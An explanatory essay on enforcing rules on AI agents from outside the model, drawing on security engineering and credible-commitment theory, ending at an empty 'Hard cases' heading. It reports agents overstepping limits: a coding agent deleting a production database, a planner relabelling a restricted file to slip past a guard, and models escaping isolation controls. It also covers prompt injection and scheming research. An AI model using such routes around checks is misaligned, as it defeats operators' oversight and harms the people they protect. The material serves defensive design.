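# Enforcing rules on an AI system from outside it: separate verifiers, append-only logs and human ratification

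## The parts of the problem: an AI system, a rule and a check

External enforcement means that something other than the AI system stops it from taking a forbidden action or ensures that the action is detected. The enforcer can be a separate checking program, a protected log or a person who must sign off on the action. This became a practical concern once companies let language models send messages, edit files and move money. Until then, developers had controlled models mostly through written instructions and training, which both depend on the model's own behaviour. Most of the ideas in external enforcement come from computer security, where engineers have long had to contain programs they could not fully trust.

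### From model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it changes nothing outside the conversation. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things such as query a database or send an email.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a model uses tools. The developer's application sends the model a request, a list of tools and the input format for each one. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured block containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far, and the model replies again. This loop continues until a reply contains no tool calls. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run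 the operation, sometimes several times before the application receives anything. In both cases the model only proposes an action in text and conventional software always carries it out, so a check can be placed between the proposal and the action.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about a hosting service for long-running agents, calls the software that runs the loop the harness. Code that the model writes runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The governed system is the AI system that a rule constrains, made up of the model and whatever acts on its output. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the governed system, and usually the enforcers too.

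A tool call also needs a valid credential, such as a password, a key or an access token, before the bank, mail server or cloud provider at the other end will accept it. With the credential, the call can have an effect, meaning a change outside the governed system, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. The receiving service usually cannot detect whether an accountant or a language model composed the request. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), guidance written with five partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists execution privileges among the key attributes of an agent. It also recommends that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

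An AI agent's credentials rarely match its task exactly. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to summarise issues from one engineering project, using a credential that opens many projects. The service that stores the issues accepts a read of any of those projects as valid. Only the organisation knows which project the agent was assigned.

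Where the credential is stored also matters. In Anthropic's first design for its hosting service, the credentials sat in the same container as the code that the model generated, so an attacker who could steer the model only had to get it to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to open new sessions without restrictions. The company moved the credentials into a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy now fetches them and makes the outside call. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter design in which a policy engine examines each proposed call and, if every test passes, issues a short-lived signed token. A gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call.

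### Guiding, preventing and exposing

A rule can apply to an action at three points. Before the model proposes an action, training or instructions in the prompt can guide it. After the proposal but before the action takes effect, a check can block the action. After the action takes effect, a record can reveal it.

Guidance changes how often a model proposes forbidden actions, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests a design with two layers. The first puts a signed, expiring token into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and tells the model that high-risk tool calls require it. This layer works only if the model complies. In the second layer, the software that runs the tools refuses any high-risk call that arrives without a valid token. With a spoofed record in the context,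 GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

One model always followed the guidance, and the other three almost never did. The second layer rejected every unauthorised call, but this follows from its design, since a call without a token cannot run. The test also recorded what the models attempted, not how a complete deployed system performed. All four models predate the current generation. A newer model might well behave like Claude Haiku 4.5, but an operator would have to test this for each model and each kind of input.

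The same weakness affects designs that build the rule more deeply into the agent. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares agent frameworks by where they enforce rules. One of them, TrustAgent, writes a safety "constitution" into the agent's working loop. Xu and colleagues class its enforcement as not guaranteed, because it relies on the agent's probabilistic logic to follow the rules. They were arguing for a competing design, but the description of TrustAgent is enough to support this conclusion.

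Exposure leaves the effect in place but lets somebody find out about it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) combines exposure with prevention by dividing work among four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on each one, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reads the ledger and reports anything unresolved. The ledger records every ruling and execution, and the agent cannot write to it.

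That last condition is essential because, the agencies warn, a malfunctioning or malicious agent can alter files, change access rights and delete audit trails, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), a Greek news report on the six agencies' guidance. People must also be ready to respond when a violation is exposed. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that three US bodies, the standards institute NIST and the security agencies CISA and NSA, have listed ten voluntary practices for such incidents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. How useful a record is depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the effect of the recorded action. A file can be restored from a separate backup, but money that a fraudster has already withdrawn may be impossible to recover.

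A rule is binding if some mechanism prevents breaches, or reliably exposes them, whatever the governed system outputs. Guidance alone cannot make a rule binding, because it works only by changing the output. It is still useful, since an agent that seldom proposes forbidden actions gives the check less to refuse and wastes less time.

### What a guarantee rests on

A guarantee is a statement that a rule holds, together with the assumptions under which it holds. A guarantee of prevention has the form "if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are all true, then whatever the model outputs, no effect breaches rule R". A guarantee of exposure has the same form but ends with "any effect that breaches rule R leaves a record that somebody will see". Every guarantee depends on assumptions, even when a vendor doesn't state them.

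Many of the assumptions concern the trusted base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the guarantee relies on it, even if it is full of bugs. Security engineers try to keep the trusted base small, because people can examine a small program closely and perhaps even prove it correct. If a rule exists only in the prompt, the model belongs to the trusted base, and nobody can yet examine a large language model in that way.

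Millstone and colleagues put a proxy between the agent and the services it uses, and they state explicitly which parts of the design they trust. They trust the platform that identifies the agent, the proxy, a connector that translates each call into terms the policy can refer to, the person who writes the policy for the data, and the service that finally executes the call. They do not trust the model, its prompt, the text that tools return or the arguments that the agent writes. The design also requires every relevant call to pass through the proxy. If the connector leaves out a field, the proxy can't check a rule about that field, and if the policy's author sets the wrong limit, the proxy will enforce it.

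The researchers tested a prototype with four models against mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems for tracking issues and requests. The evaluation had 3,621 trials, and its main comparison was between agents given only prompts and agents that also had the proxy. With the proxy, the share of trials with a forbidden exposure or effect fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share in which agents fulfilled the task also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but useful completions that stayed within the rules rose by 21.8 percentage points. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, whose production system the prototype simplifies, so an independent replication would make the results more convincing.

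In four trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that had never entered its context, because the agent had reconstructed it from other information. The proxy had kept the value out of what the model read, as intended, but it did not guarantee that the value would stay secret.

### Three ways a rule gets broken

Some breaches are honest mistakes. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* recounts how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token from an unrelated file, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production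 data and confessed in writing*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also authorised deletions. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Crane later said that the data had been recovered.

Written rules were in place, but in a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, Crane said that Cursor's built-in instructions and his company's own project rules had failed simultaneously. The rule that the agent cited afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a system that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it, but when the rule is an instruction in a prompt, the model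 has to make that extension itself, just when it is going wrong. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of its behaviour, which is poor evidence of what went on inside the model. Separately from the rules, the token's broad permissions allowed the agent's bad guess to take effect.

Breaches can also come from manipulated input. Agents read emails, web pages and documents that other people write, and an attacker can plant text there that the model follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that because agents need such text to do their work, execution requires a separate check of authority. *ActGov* (2026) points out that a parameter can be harmless when the user supplied it and malicious when it came from an untrusted email. The check therefore has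 to cover the value's source as well as the value itself. This sort of breach can happen even if the operator was not careless and the model has no tendency to break rules. InfoCom notes that some companies accept that prompt injection may never have a complete technical solution.

The last source is a system whose aims conflict with the rule. Training might leave a model with a goal that the rule obstructs, so that the system works around the rule or hides a breach. The agencies' guidance has a related category, behavioural risk, for agents that pursue a goal in ways their designers did not foresee. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the guidance's advice to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". This category is broader than contrary aims, because an agent can pursue a goal in an unexpected way without any tendency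 to evade controls.

These causes put different demands on a check. An attacker will search for a gap in it, and a system with contrary aims might do so over many attempts and with detailed knowledge of the set-up, whereas an honest error would hit a gap only by chance. A check that catches 99 accidental breaches in 100 could therefore miss every deliberate one if they all go through the same gap. A single tool call may look identical in all three cases, so Millstone and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted throughout and claim nothing that depends on telling the causes apart. That seems the right starting point for a binding rule, though an operator who wants to repair the system after a breach will still need to know the cause.

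### The payment example

A company uses an agent to prepare payments to its suppliers. The company's one rule for the agent is that no more than $10,000 in total may go to a new account in one day without a named person's signature. An account is new if the company never paid into it before that day.

The company is the operator and the agent is the governed system. The agent reads the invoices and bank details that the suppliers send. The bank carries out payment orders that arrive with the company's credential. The named person is an employee in the finance department.

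The limit applies to the day's total, so the rule covers two payments of $6,000 to the same new account, although it would cover neither alone. Millstone and colleagues say a boundary should handle cumulative limits like this one, and calls that must wait for a person's decision. They tested neither cumulative limits nor lasting human approvals, so their results give little evidence of how well a boundary would enforce a rule like the company's.

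Three mechanisms can enforce such a rule from outside, provided that the governed system cannot alter or bypass them. A verifier is a process separate from the governed system that tests a proposed action against the rule, then allows, refuses or escalates it. An append-only log accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or removing old ones without detection. Ratification is the human approval that a proposed action needs before it can take effect.

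## Why a guarantee depends on where the rule is enforced

A guarantee is worth little to an operator unless it holds when the governed system goes wrong. The $10,000 rule makes little difference while the payment agent reads its invoices correctly and pays only real suppliers. It matters when the agent misreads an invoice, follows an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in one, or pursues an aim that the company never gave it.

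Suppose the company puts the check inside the agent. The prompt tells the model to add up the day's payments to new accounts before each order and to stop at $10,000. Whether the model does the sum, gets it right and acts on the result depends on its trained weights and the text in its context. The same weights and context also produce the payment order.

Many things can change that state. The sentence "we have used this account for years" in an invoice can affect both the model's choice of payee and its judgement of whether the account is new. Developers can also change the state accidentally. Xu and colleagues describe "prompt drift", where a small edit to a prompt causes failures somewhere else. In their hypothetical example, a developer adjusts a prompt to make an agent sound more professional, and the agent starts to misclassify support tickets. Training changes the weights, so a new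 version of the model can propose different payments and check them differently. A model whose aims conflict with the limit would also have a reason to skip the check.

An internal check therefore guarantees only that the payments stay within the limit if the model applies the rule correctly. That condition is almost the same as the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that the agent will follow the rule has much the same reason to doubt that it will check itself properly.

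Suppose, for illustration, that the agent proposes a forbidden payment on one day in 100, and the check misses one forbidden payment in 100. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden payment goes through on one day in 10,000. If the same planted sentence causes both failures every time, that happens on one day in 100, the same rate as with no check.

Now suppose that a separate program holds the bank credential and keeps its own total of the payments. The payments will then stay within the limit, whatever the model outputs, as long as the program adds correctly, its list of known accounts is accurate and the agent has no other way to reach the bank. None of these conditions depends on the model being in a good state. Any of them could be false, but an engineer can investigate them by reading the short program, comparing its list with the bank's records and searching for other copies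 of the credential. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no general method can decide how every program behaves, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one short program.

This argument favours external checks only where their assumptions are easier to examine. A large, badly written checking program could be worse than a careful model. A check that runs outside the model may also be only partly separate from it, because the check may still depend on data that the model can alter.

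### Unwilling and unable

Economists and political theorists have studied a similar problem, called credible commitment. They ask when one party can believe another's promise. A promise is easier to believe if the person who made it cannot break it, because nobody then has to judge whether they are willing to.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. If the seller knows this, he has little reason to believe the buyer's word that he will not go higher. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather lose the house. The seller can believe the offer without judging the buyer's character.

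The bet makes a higher price expensive but still possible. Other devices, such as time locks on bank vaults, remove the option altogether. Schelling also mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm or the lock. A robber gains nothing by frightening such a driver, because the driver can't open the truck. Similarly, an attacker who uses prompt injection to persuade the payment agent to send $50,000 gains nothing if the agent can't complete the payment.

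These devices have their own weaknesses. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An external check fails in the same way if somebody can persuade whoever runs it to make an exception. Operators can also often revise their own rules.

Much of the writing on commitment concerns people who bind themselves. The usual example is Ulysses, whose crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster writes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people precommit to avoid temptation or to make themselves unable to give in to it. In the preface, he explains that he changed his mind about political constitutions and came to think that their makers were mostly binding other people. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. An operator who limits an AI agent is doing something similar, because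 the agent does not normally ask for the limit and the limit does not depend on its consent.

Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since he gives one order before the Sirens sing and the opposite order while they are singing. An enforcer that accepts new instructions from the system it governs would be like a crew that unties Ulysses when he shouts.

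The best historical evidence comes from North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of seventeenth-century English government. A ruler can make his promises believable by behaving responsibly for a long time, or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking them. North and Weingast say that scholars have very rarely seen the first method work, largely because rulers under financial strain eventually broke their agreements. In 1604–05 the English Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. The Crown had good reason to protect its reputation, since it would want to borrow again. But a king who may lose a war this year cares less about the terms on which he can borrow in ten years, so his reputation protects lenders least in a crisis, when he is most likely to default.

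The courts could not solve this problem while the king could dismiss judges at will. The Crown openly dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against it. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer remove judges at will. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now believed the government's promises.

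Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto can make a government's promises more credible, but that this depends on the society's partisan interests. A veto does little to protect lenders if the people who hold it would also gain from default. Human ratification can fail in the same way, because the approver may share the operator's interest in letting a payment through. A verifier gains nothing from the payment, but it can still enforce a rule that the operator wrote badly.

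### Changing the mind while keeping the check

If the location argument is right, an external guarantee should still hold when an operator damages, replaces or deceives the governed system. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested this in *Where Reliability Lives*, using a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow. Its software inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. An append-only ledger receives every act they attempt and accepts or refuses it by checking it against the state of the simulated world. The inhabitants' beliefs do not affect the decision.

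The researchers kept this enforcement fixed and tracked five properties that they had chosen in advance:

- The settlement has a single accepted history.
- Every invalid act receives a refusal with a specific reason.
- An inhabitant can recover its duties from the institution's record alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

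They then altered the inhabitants' minds in several ways. In one set of runs they removed the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs. The average store of beliefs grew from 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts per simulated week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. The five properties held, but the inhabitants attempted no invalid acts in these runs, so the ledger had nothing to refuse. In other runs the researchers killed the minds mid-task and started fresh ones ten game-minutes later. The new minds recovered their duties from the institution's record and repeated no work the ledger had already accepted.

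The researchers also replaced the original rule-based minds with a panel of language-model agents, all running deepseek-v4-flash. The panel made 2,581 claims that a duty was complete, and none was false. This is good evidence that the panel reported accurately, but almost no evidence about how the ledger would handle a lie, because the check never had a false claim to refuse. Marsden and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that this property held but that they did not test it under load.

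The false-testimony experiment tested the ledger much more heavily. The researchers told every inhabitant about ore that had never existed. In three runs the inhabitants trusted the source, and in three more the claim bypassed the trust setting and went straight into their beliefs. In each of these six runs, the inhabitants tried to act on the imaginary ore roughly 900 times. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts, and the researchers could trace 5,448 of them through every step from the false statement to the refusal.

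One could object that the ledger rejected impossible acts because its designers wrote it to. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, but still have to test whether they do under load. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the experiment mainly a test of one implementation. In that implementation, what the ledger accepted as valid stayed the same even though the inhabitants' behaviour changed enormously.

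The experiment covers one simulated world, with three runs in each of these conditions and one language model as the replacement. The researchers have not yet released the software needed to repeat it. A more serious limit is that no capable agent had a reason to look for a way around the ledger. The deceived inhabitants showed no cunning and repeated the same hopeless act hundreds of times. The results therefore support external enforcement against error and deception, but do not show how it would perform against an agent with contrary aims.

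Another part of the study gives reason for caution about external checks. The researchers kept the minds fixed and changed the evidence available to a tribunal that had to decide why parts of the mine had collapsed. One rule recorded the previous reading beside each warning sign, so the tribunal could tell a sudden alarm from an old one. Adding this rule reduced false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts on cases of real sabotage.

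The researchers then removed some of these notes. With half of them or more missing, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 in 102 verdicts. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine health indicator even improved. Only a record from inside the mechanism that used the notes revealed the fault. An external check may be easier to inspect than a model, but this helps only if someone inspects the part where the fault occurs.

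### A written constitution and an external guard

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) compared guidance and enforcement on the same tasks. A language model planning work for an organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file that it needs a specialist to process. One specialist works inside Alpha. A more attractive one works for another organisation, Beta, and may receive the file only after approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised procedure removes sensitive content.

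The outside specialist was always worth 10 points, and sending the file out with approval earned 9. The study lowered the value of the inside route, the easiest way to obey, from 10 points to 8, 5 and then 2. Four models each faced 96 scenarios under six arrangements, for a total of 2,304 episodes, or 384 per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed within the rules |
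|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written constitution | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule, with the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| External guard that reads the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| External guard that reads the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

The constitution was text in the prompt, with nothing to enforce it. Under one of its rules, summarising, translating or relabelling a file did not lift the restriction on it. Planners given this text never attempted a forbidden transfer in the 384 episodes. With the guard that read the original permission, planners attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt and returned control to the planner, which then completed the task within the rules in 44 of those episodes.

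The other guard failed because it relied on a permission that the planner could change. In some scenarios, an ordinary operation such as relabelling made the file look free to share even though the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations occurred in these scenarios. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 and Mistral Small 4 the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. In one episode, DeepSeek's planner detected that the current policy blocked the better-paid route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, although nobody had told it to look for a loophole. In a smaller set of difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule under this guard in 25% of episodes, so using a more expensive model did not remove the problem.

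The guard ran outside the model, but the model could edit the information that the guard used. The operator was therefore depending on the model's behaviour again, as with an internal check. Running a guard outside the model is not enough if the model can still edit the guard's evidence.

The constitution and the better guard both scored zero violations, but these results support different conclusions. The constitution's score is a sample of how four models behaved. With no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, according to the 95% upper bound that Abdullah X reports. When the study reworded the tasks, the violation rate under the constitution rose to 1.7%, while the guard still allowed none. Planners given both a detailed rule and the file's original permission committed seven violations, although the extra information should have made the right choice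 clearer.

The guard's result of zero follows from its design, so it will hold for other models and wordings as long as the record of permissions is correct and every transfer has to pass through the guard. An operator has to check both conditions, but can do so without predicting what the model will propose.

The study does not show that a constitution is better than a weak guard, even though the table might suggest it. The two arrangements differed in information as well as enforcement. Planners were told in the constitution that relabelling changes nothing, but in the instructions for the weaker guard they were told which permission it would read. The tasks were also artificial and lasted at most six actions, and the planners had no tools connected to real services.

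### What a good disposition can do that a check cannot

An agent with good judgement can handle situations that no rule anticipates. Suppose a company receives an email, apparently from a supplier, with new bank details, followed by an invoice for $9,000. The payment is below the company's limit, so a verifier that enforces only that limit will allow it. A careful agent might notice that the sender's address differs from the usual one by a single letter, and ask someone before paying. No list of rules is likely to cover every such clue. A company that had to choose between a sensible agent and a strict limit could reasonably prefer the agent.

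Schelling helps explain why rules leave these gaps. A threat is credible only if both sides can tell when someone has crossed the line, so it has to attach to visible acts rather than intentions. Punishment may have to be for carrying weapons rather than for using them. Similarly, the company wants to prevent fraud but cannot see it in a payment order, so the payment rule limits the amount and the account, which are visible. As a result, the rule allows small frauds and delays some large honest payments.

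The two experiments also give this objection some support. In Copperhollow, the ledger kept the false claim about the imaginary ore out of the accepted history, but some inhabitants still wasted time on it. Those who distrusted the source rejected the claim and wasted no effort. When another inhabitant had reserved something they needed, the original minds tried to take it about 41 times per run, while the language-model panel tried between one and three times and then stopped. Refusing these attempts protected the record in both cases, but the panel interfered much less.

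Abdullah X found a similar gap in a second experiment, where a cap limited the size of requests but did not stop agents from asking for more than they needed. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the system capped every request at 30 units. When agents needed fewer than 30 and had instructions to maximise everyone's total benefit, they requested exactly 30 in only 2 of 256 decisions while the cap was hidden. The number rose to 16 when the agents could see the cap, and fell to zero after Abdullah X added a short instruction to request only what the task needed.

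All of this is a good reason to want well-disposed agents, but enforcement is still needed for the occasions when their disposition fails. North and Weingast similarly argue that political institutions complement a ruler's reputation by constraining him when reputation is not enough. In the payment example, the agent's judgement covers a wide range of suspicious invoices without any guarantee, while the verifier can guarantee a limit on one kind of loss even when that judgement fails.

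Better methods for examining models could weaken the case for external enforcement. If researchers could show that a model obeys a rule under every possible input, an operator could trust an internal check as much as a well-built external one. Tests cannot show this because they cover only the inputs somebody tried, and the constitution's score fell below perfect when the wording changed.

The balance also depends on how much of the possible harm an operator can describe in terms of visible acts. A company can do this fairly well for payments, where the amount, account and date matter most. It is much harder for an agent that gives medical advice, where a single misleading sentence may cause the harm. Most of the protection there has to come from the model's disposition, and the operator should not call that protection a guarantee.

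## What counts as outside the governed system

To judge whether a check is outside the governed system, it is better to ask which parts of the enforcement that system can change than whether the check runs in a separate program. A check in a separate program can still depend on the model, as Abdullah X's weaker guard did when it read a permission that the planner could edit.

### The reference monitor

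Computer security engineers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to read files they weren't cleared to see. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that most systems gave some protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack. The operating system had to keep users apart, but nearly all of it ran with unrestricted access to memory. An error anywhere in its 100,000 or more instructions could let an attacker take control, and Anderson judged it virtually impossible to validate a program of that size.

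Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a running program to use a file, a device or another program with what the program's user is allowed to do. A working version has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a mechanism that an attacker can alter.
- It must run every time, for all programs, including the operating system itself.
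- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it is correct.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a system check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also wary of reusing the results of earlier checks, because a user's authority may have changed since. In the payment example, a verifier that restarts at noon must not reset the day's total to zero, and it must stop treating an account as known once the company removes it from the list.

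Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why the program should be small. A mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, because users rarely try that path. Somebody has to find the mistake by reading the program line by line, which is practical only for a short program.

A check can meet these requirements while running on the same computer as the program it constrains. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a design in which a hardware register holds the start and length of the memory area that a program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. A program could escape by loading a new value into the register, so the hardware allows this only while a "privileged state bit" is on. A user's program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also transfers control to the supervisor, the trusted program in charge, at a fixed entry point, so the user's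 program never runs with the bit on.

### A definition based on control

The enforcement of a rule depends on several things:

- the routes by which the effect can occur
- the checking program
- the text of the rule
- the facts that the program consults
- the channel that carries the decision to whatever executes the action

For a given rule, a check is outside the governed system if the system cannot change anything that enforcement of the rule depends on, either directly or by changing something that controls it. The only exception is the proposed action, which the check must treat purely as data to test.

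The day's running total needs a small exception because the payment agent changes it. The agent can do so only by making payments that the verifier has allowed and counted, so it cannot use the total to get around the limit.

The date is easier to overlook. The company's limit resets each day, so an agent that could supply the verifier's date could send $10,000 as often as it liked. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), the environment timestamps each event when the monitor intercepts it, so the agent cannot set the time.

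The monitor in that paper allows a proposed event only if the rules permit it given the history so far. The paper proves that the resulting sequence of events obeys the rules, without assuming anything about how the language model behaves. The proof does assume that every relevant effect passes through the monitor and that software correctly translates each raw call into an event. If the bank's interface has a "refund" command that also sends money, and the software does not translate it into a payment, the proof does not apply to the company's system.

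Anderson also wanted the mechanism to be small enough for people to find its mistakes, because a check can be outside the system and still be wrong.

### An audit of agents as operating systems

In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to AI agents. The title refers to ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode. They argue that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system, since it starts programs, manages files, uses the network and loads extensions. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in agents.

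| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---:|
| Fully matched, with essentially the same behaviour | 11 |
| Degraded: present, but the protection fails if the model disobeys or the agent takes a route that the check does not cover | 26 |
| Missing | 65 |
| Changed: present, but with different behaviour, such as a log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |

They also labelled nine items as novel, with no operating-system equivalent. Of the 11 full matches, seven are ordinary functions and four are protections, and all four protections sit at the boundary between the agent and its host computer. Inside the agent, the user's request, a web page and a downloaded file all reach the same model, whose output runs with the user's full authority. A sandbox around the whole agent could stop the payment agent from contacting anyone except the bank, but a payment requested by a fraudster would still reach the bank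 with the same authority as a genuine one.

The counts rest mainly on analysis. Li and colleagues assigned 84 verdicts by reasoning from documentation and design, and tested 25 mechanisms in experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), all using the same model. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. They calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate. However, they chose the tested mechanisms partly because the documentation left them unclear, so the rate may not apply to the others. They also report no success rates for attacks, so the audit is better evidence of where protections are missing than of how much harm results.

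Li and colleagues also assessed how well common defences meet Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the prompt failed all three, because the model may not follow them, planted text can override them, and nobody can inspect the network well enough to verify their effect. The defences outside the model were tamper-proof and always ran, at least on the paths they covered, but several were only partly verifiable.

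The researchers conclude that a reliable defence must sit outside the model, but that this is not enough. The check must also cover every path, and a second model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent controls. The experiments directly support the claim that an outside position is not enough, while the claim that it is necessary follows from the requirements.

Li and colleagues place the boundary at the model, but the governed system also includes the software that acts on the model's output. A check inside that software is outside the model, but the agent may still be able to change it.

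### The ladder of separation

The company could put its payment limit in any of the six places in the table. The governed system would generally have to control more to break the rule if the limit is in a place further down the table.

| Where the limit sits | What the governed system would have to control |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | Only its own output |
| Trained behaviour | Only its own output, though training makes a breach less likely |
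| Code in the process that runs the agent | The code, memory or settings of that process |
| A separate process under the same user account | The files that both processes can edit, or the checking process itself |
| A separate account or machine | An administrator's credential, or a flaw in the software that keeps the two apart |
| A separate organisation | The other organisation's systems, or a person there who can change the limit |

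Wherever a program does the checking, a second route to the bank would also defeat the limit.

Training can make a model break a rule much less often, but the rule is still inside the system. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with the evaluation group Apollo Research on covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Both models are now old, but OpenAI still did not rely on training alone for the much newer GPT-6 Astra. It also isolated the model more strictly and monitored everything the model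 did internally, including its written reasoning.

How well a check works when it runs in the agent's own process depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a "pay supplier" function, with an amount and an account number, has no obvious way to alter the code that adds up the payments. An agent that can also run commands or edit files may be able to change that code or its settings. Adding a new tool can therefore bring a check inside the governed system, even if nobody changes the check itself.

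Moving the check into a separate process gives limited protection if both processes use the same account. Operating systems grant most permissions to accounts, so two programs under one account can usually edit the same files and stop each other. Li and colleagues found that, with all three coding agents, a process could read secrets such as access keys from another process belonging to the same user. An agent could therefore read the bank credential from a verifier that runs under the agent's account.

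*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a verifier called ARM, which runs in a separate process and forwards calls from the model to its tools. The paper claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. The claim that ARM always runs depends on a stated assumption that the model has no other path to the tools. Running in a separate process is also not enough to prevent tampering, because an agent with a general command line could edit ARM's files if its account had permission.

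If the check runs under a separate account or on a separate machine, the agent has to get past the operating system or the network to reach it. The software enforcing that separation then becomes part of the trusted base, and it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

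A limit that the bank enforces is even harder to defeat. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different programs, people or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. If the company and the bank must both agree to raise the limit, an agent that steals the company administrator's password cannot raise it alone. The bank may also be independent of the operator, which matters when the operator wants an exception.

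A separate organisation may still check only some of the paths an agent's requests can take. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that coverage depends on how an application sends its requests. For some types of request, OpenAI can detect a problem and block further execution. For others it can only send an alert, and this monitoring does not cover one older type. The monitoring also runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before OpenAI identifies a problem. OpenAI tells developers to keep their own safeguards.

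### Hard cases

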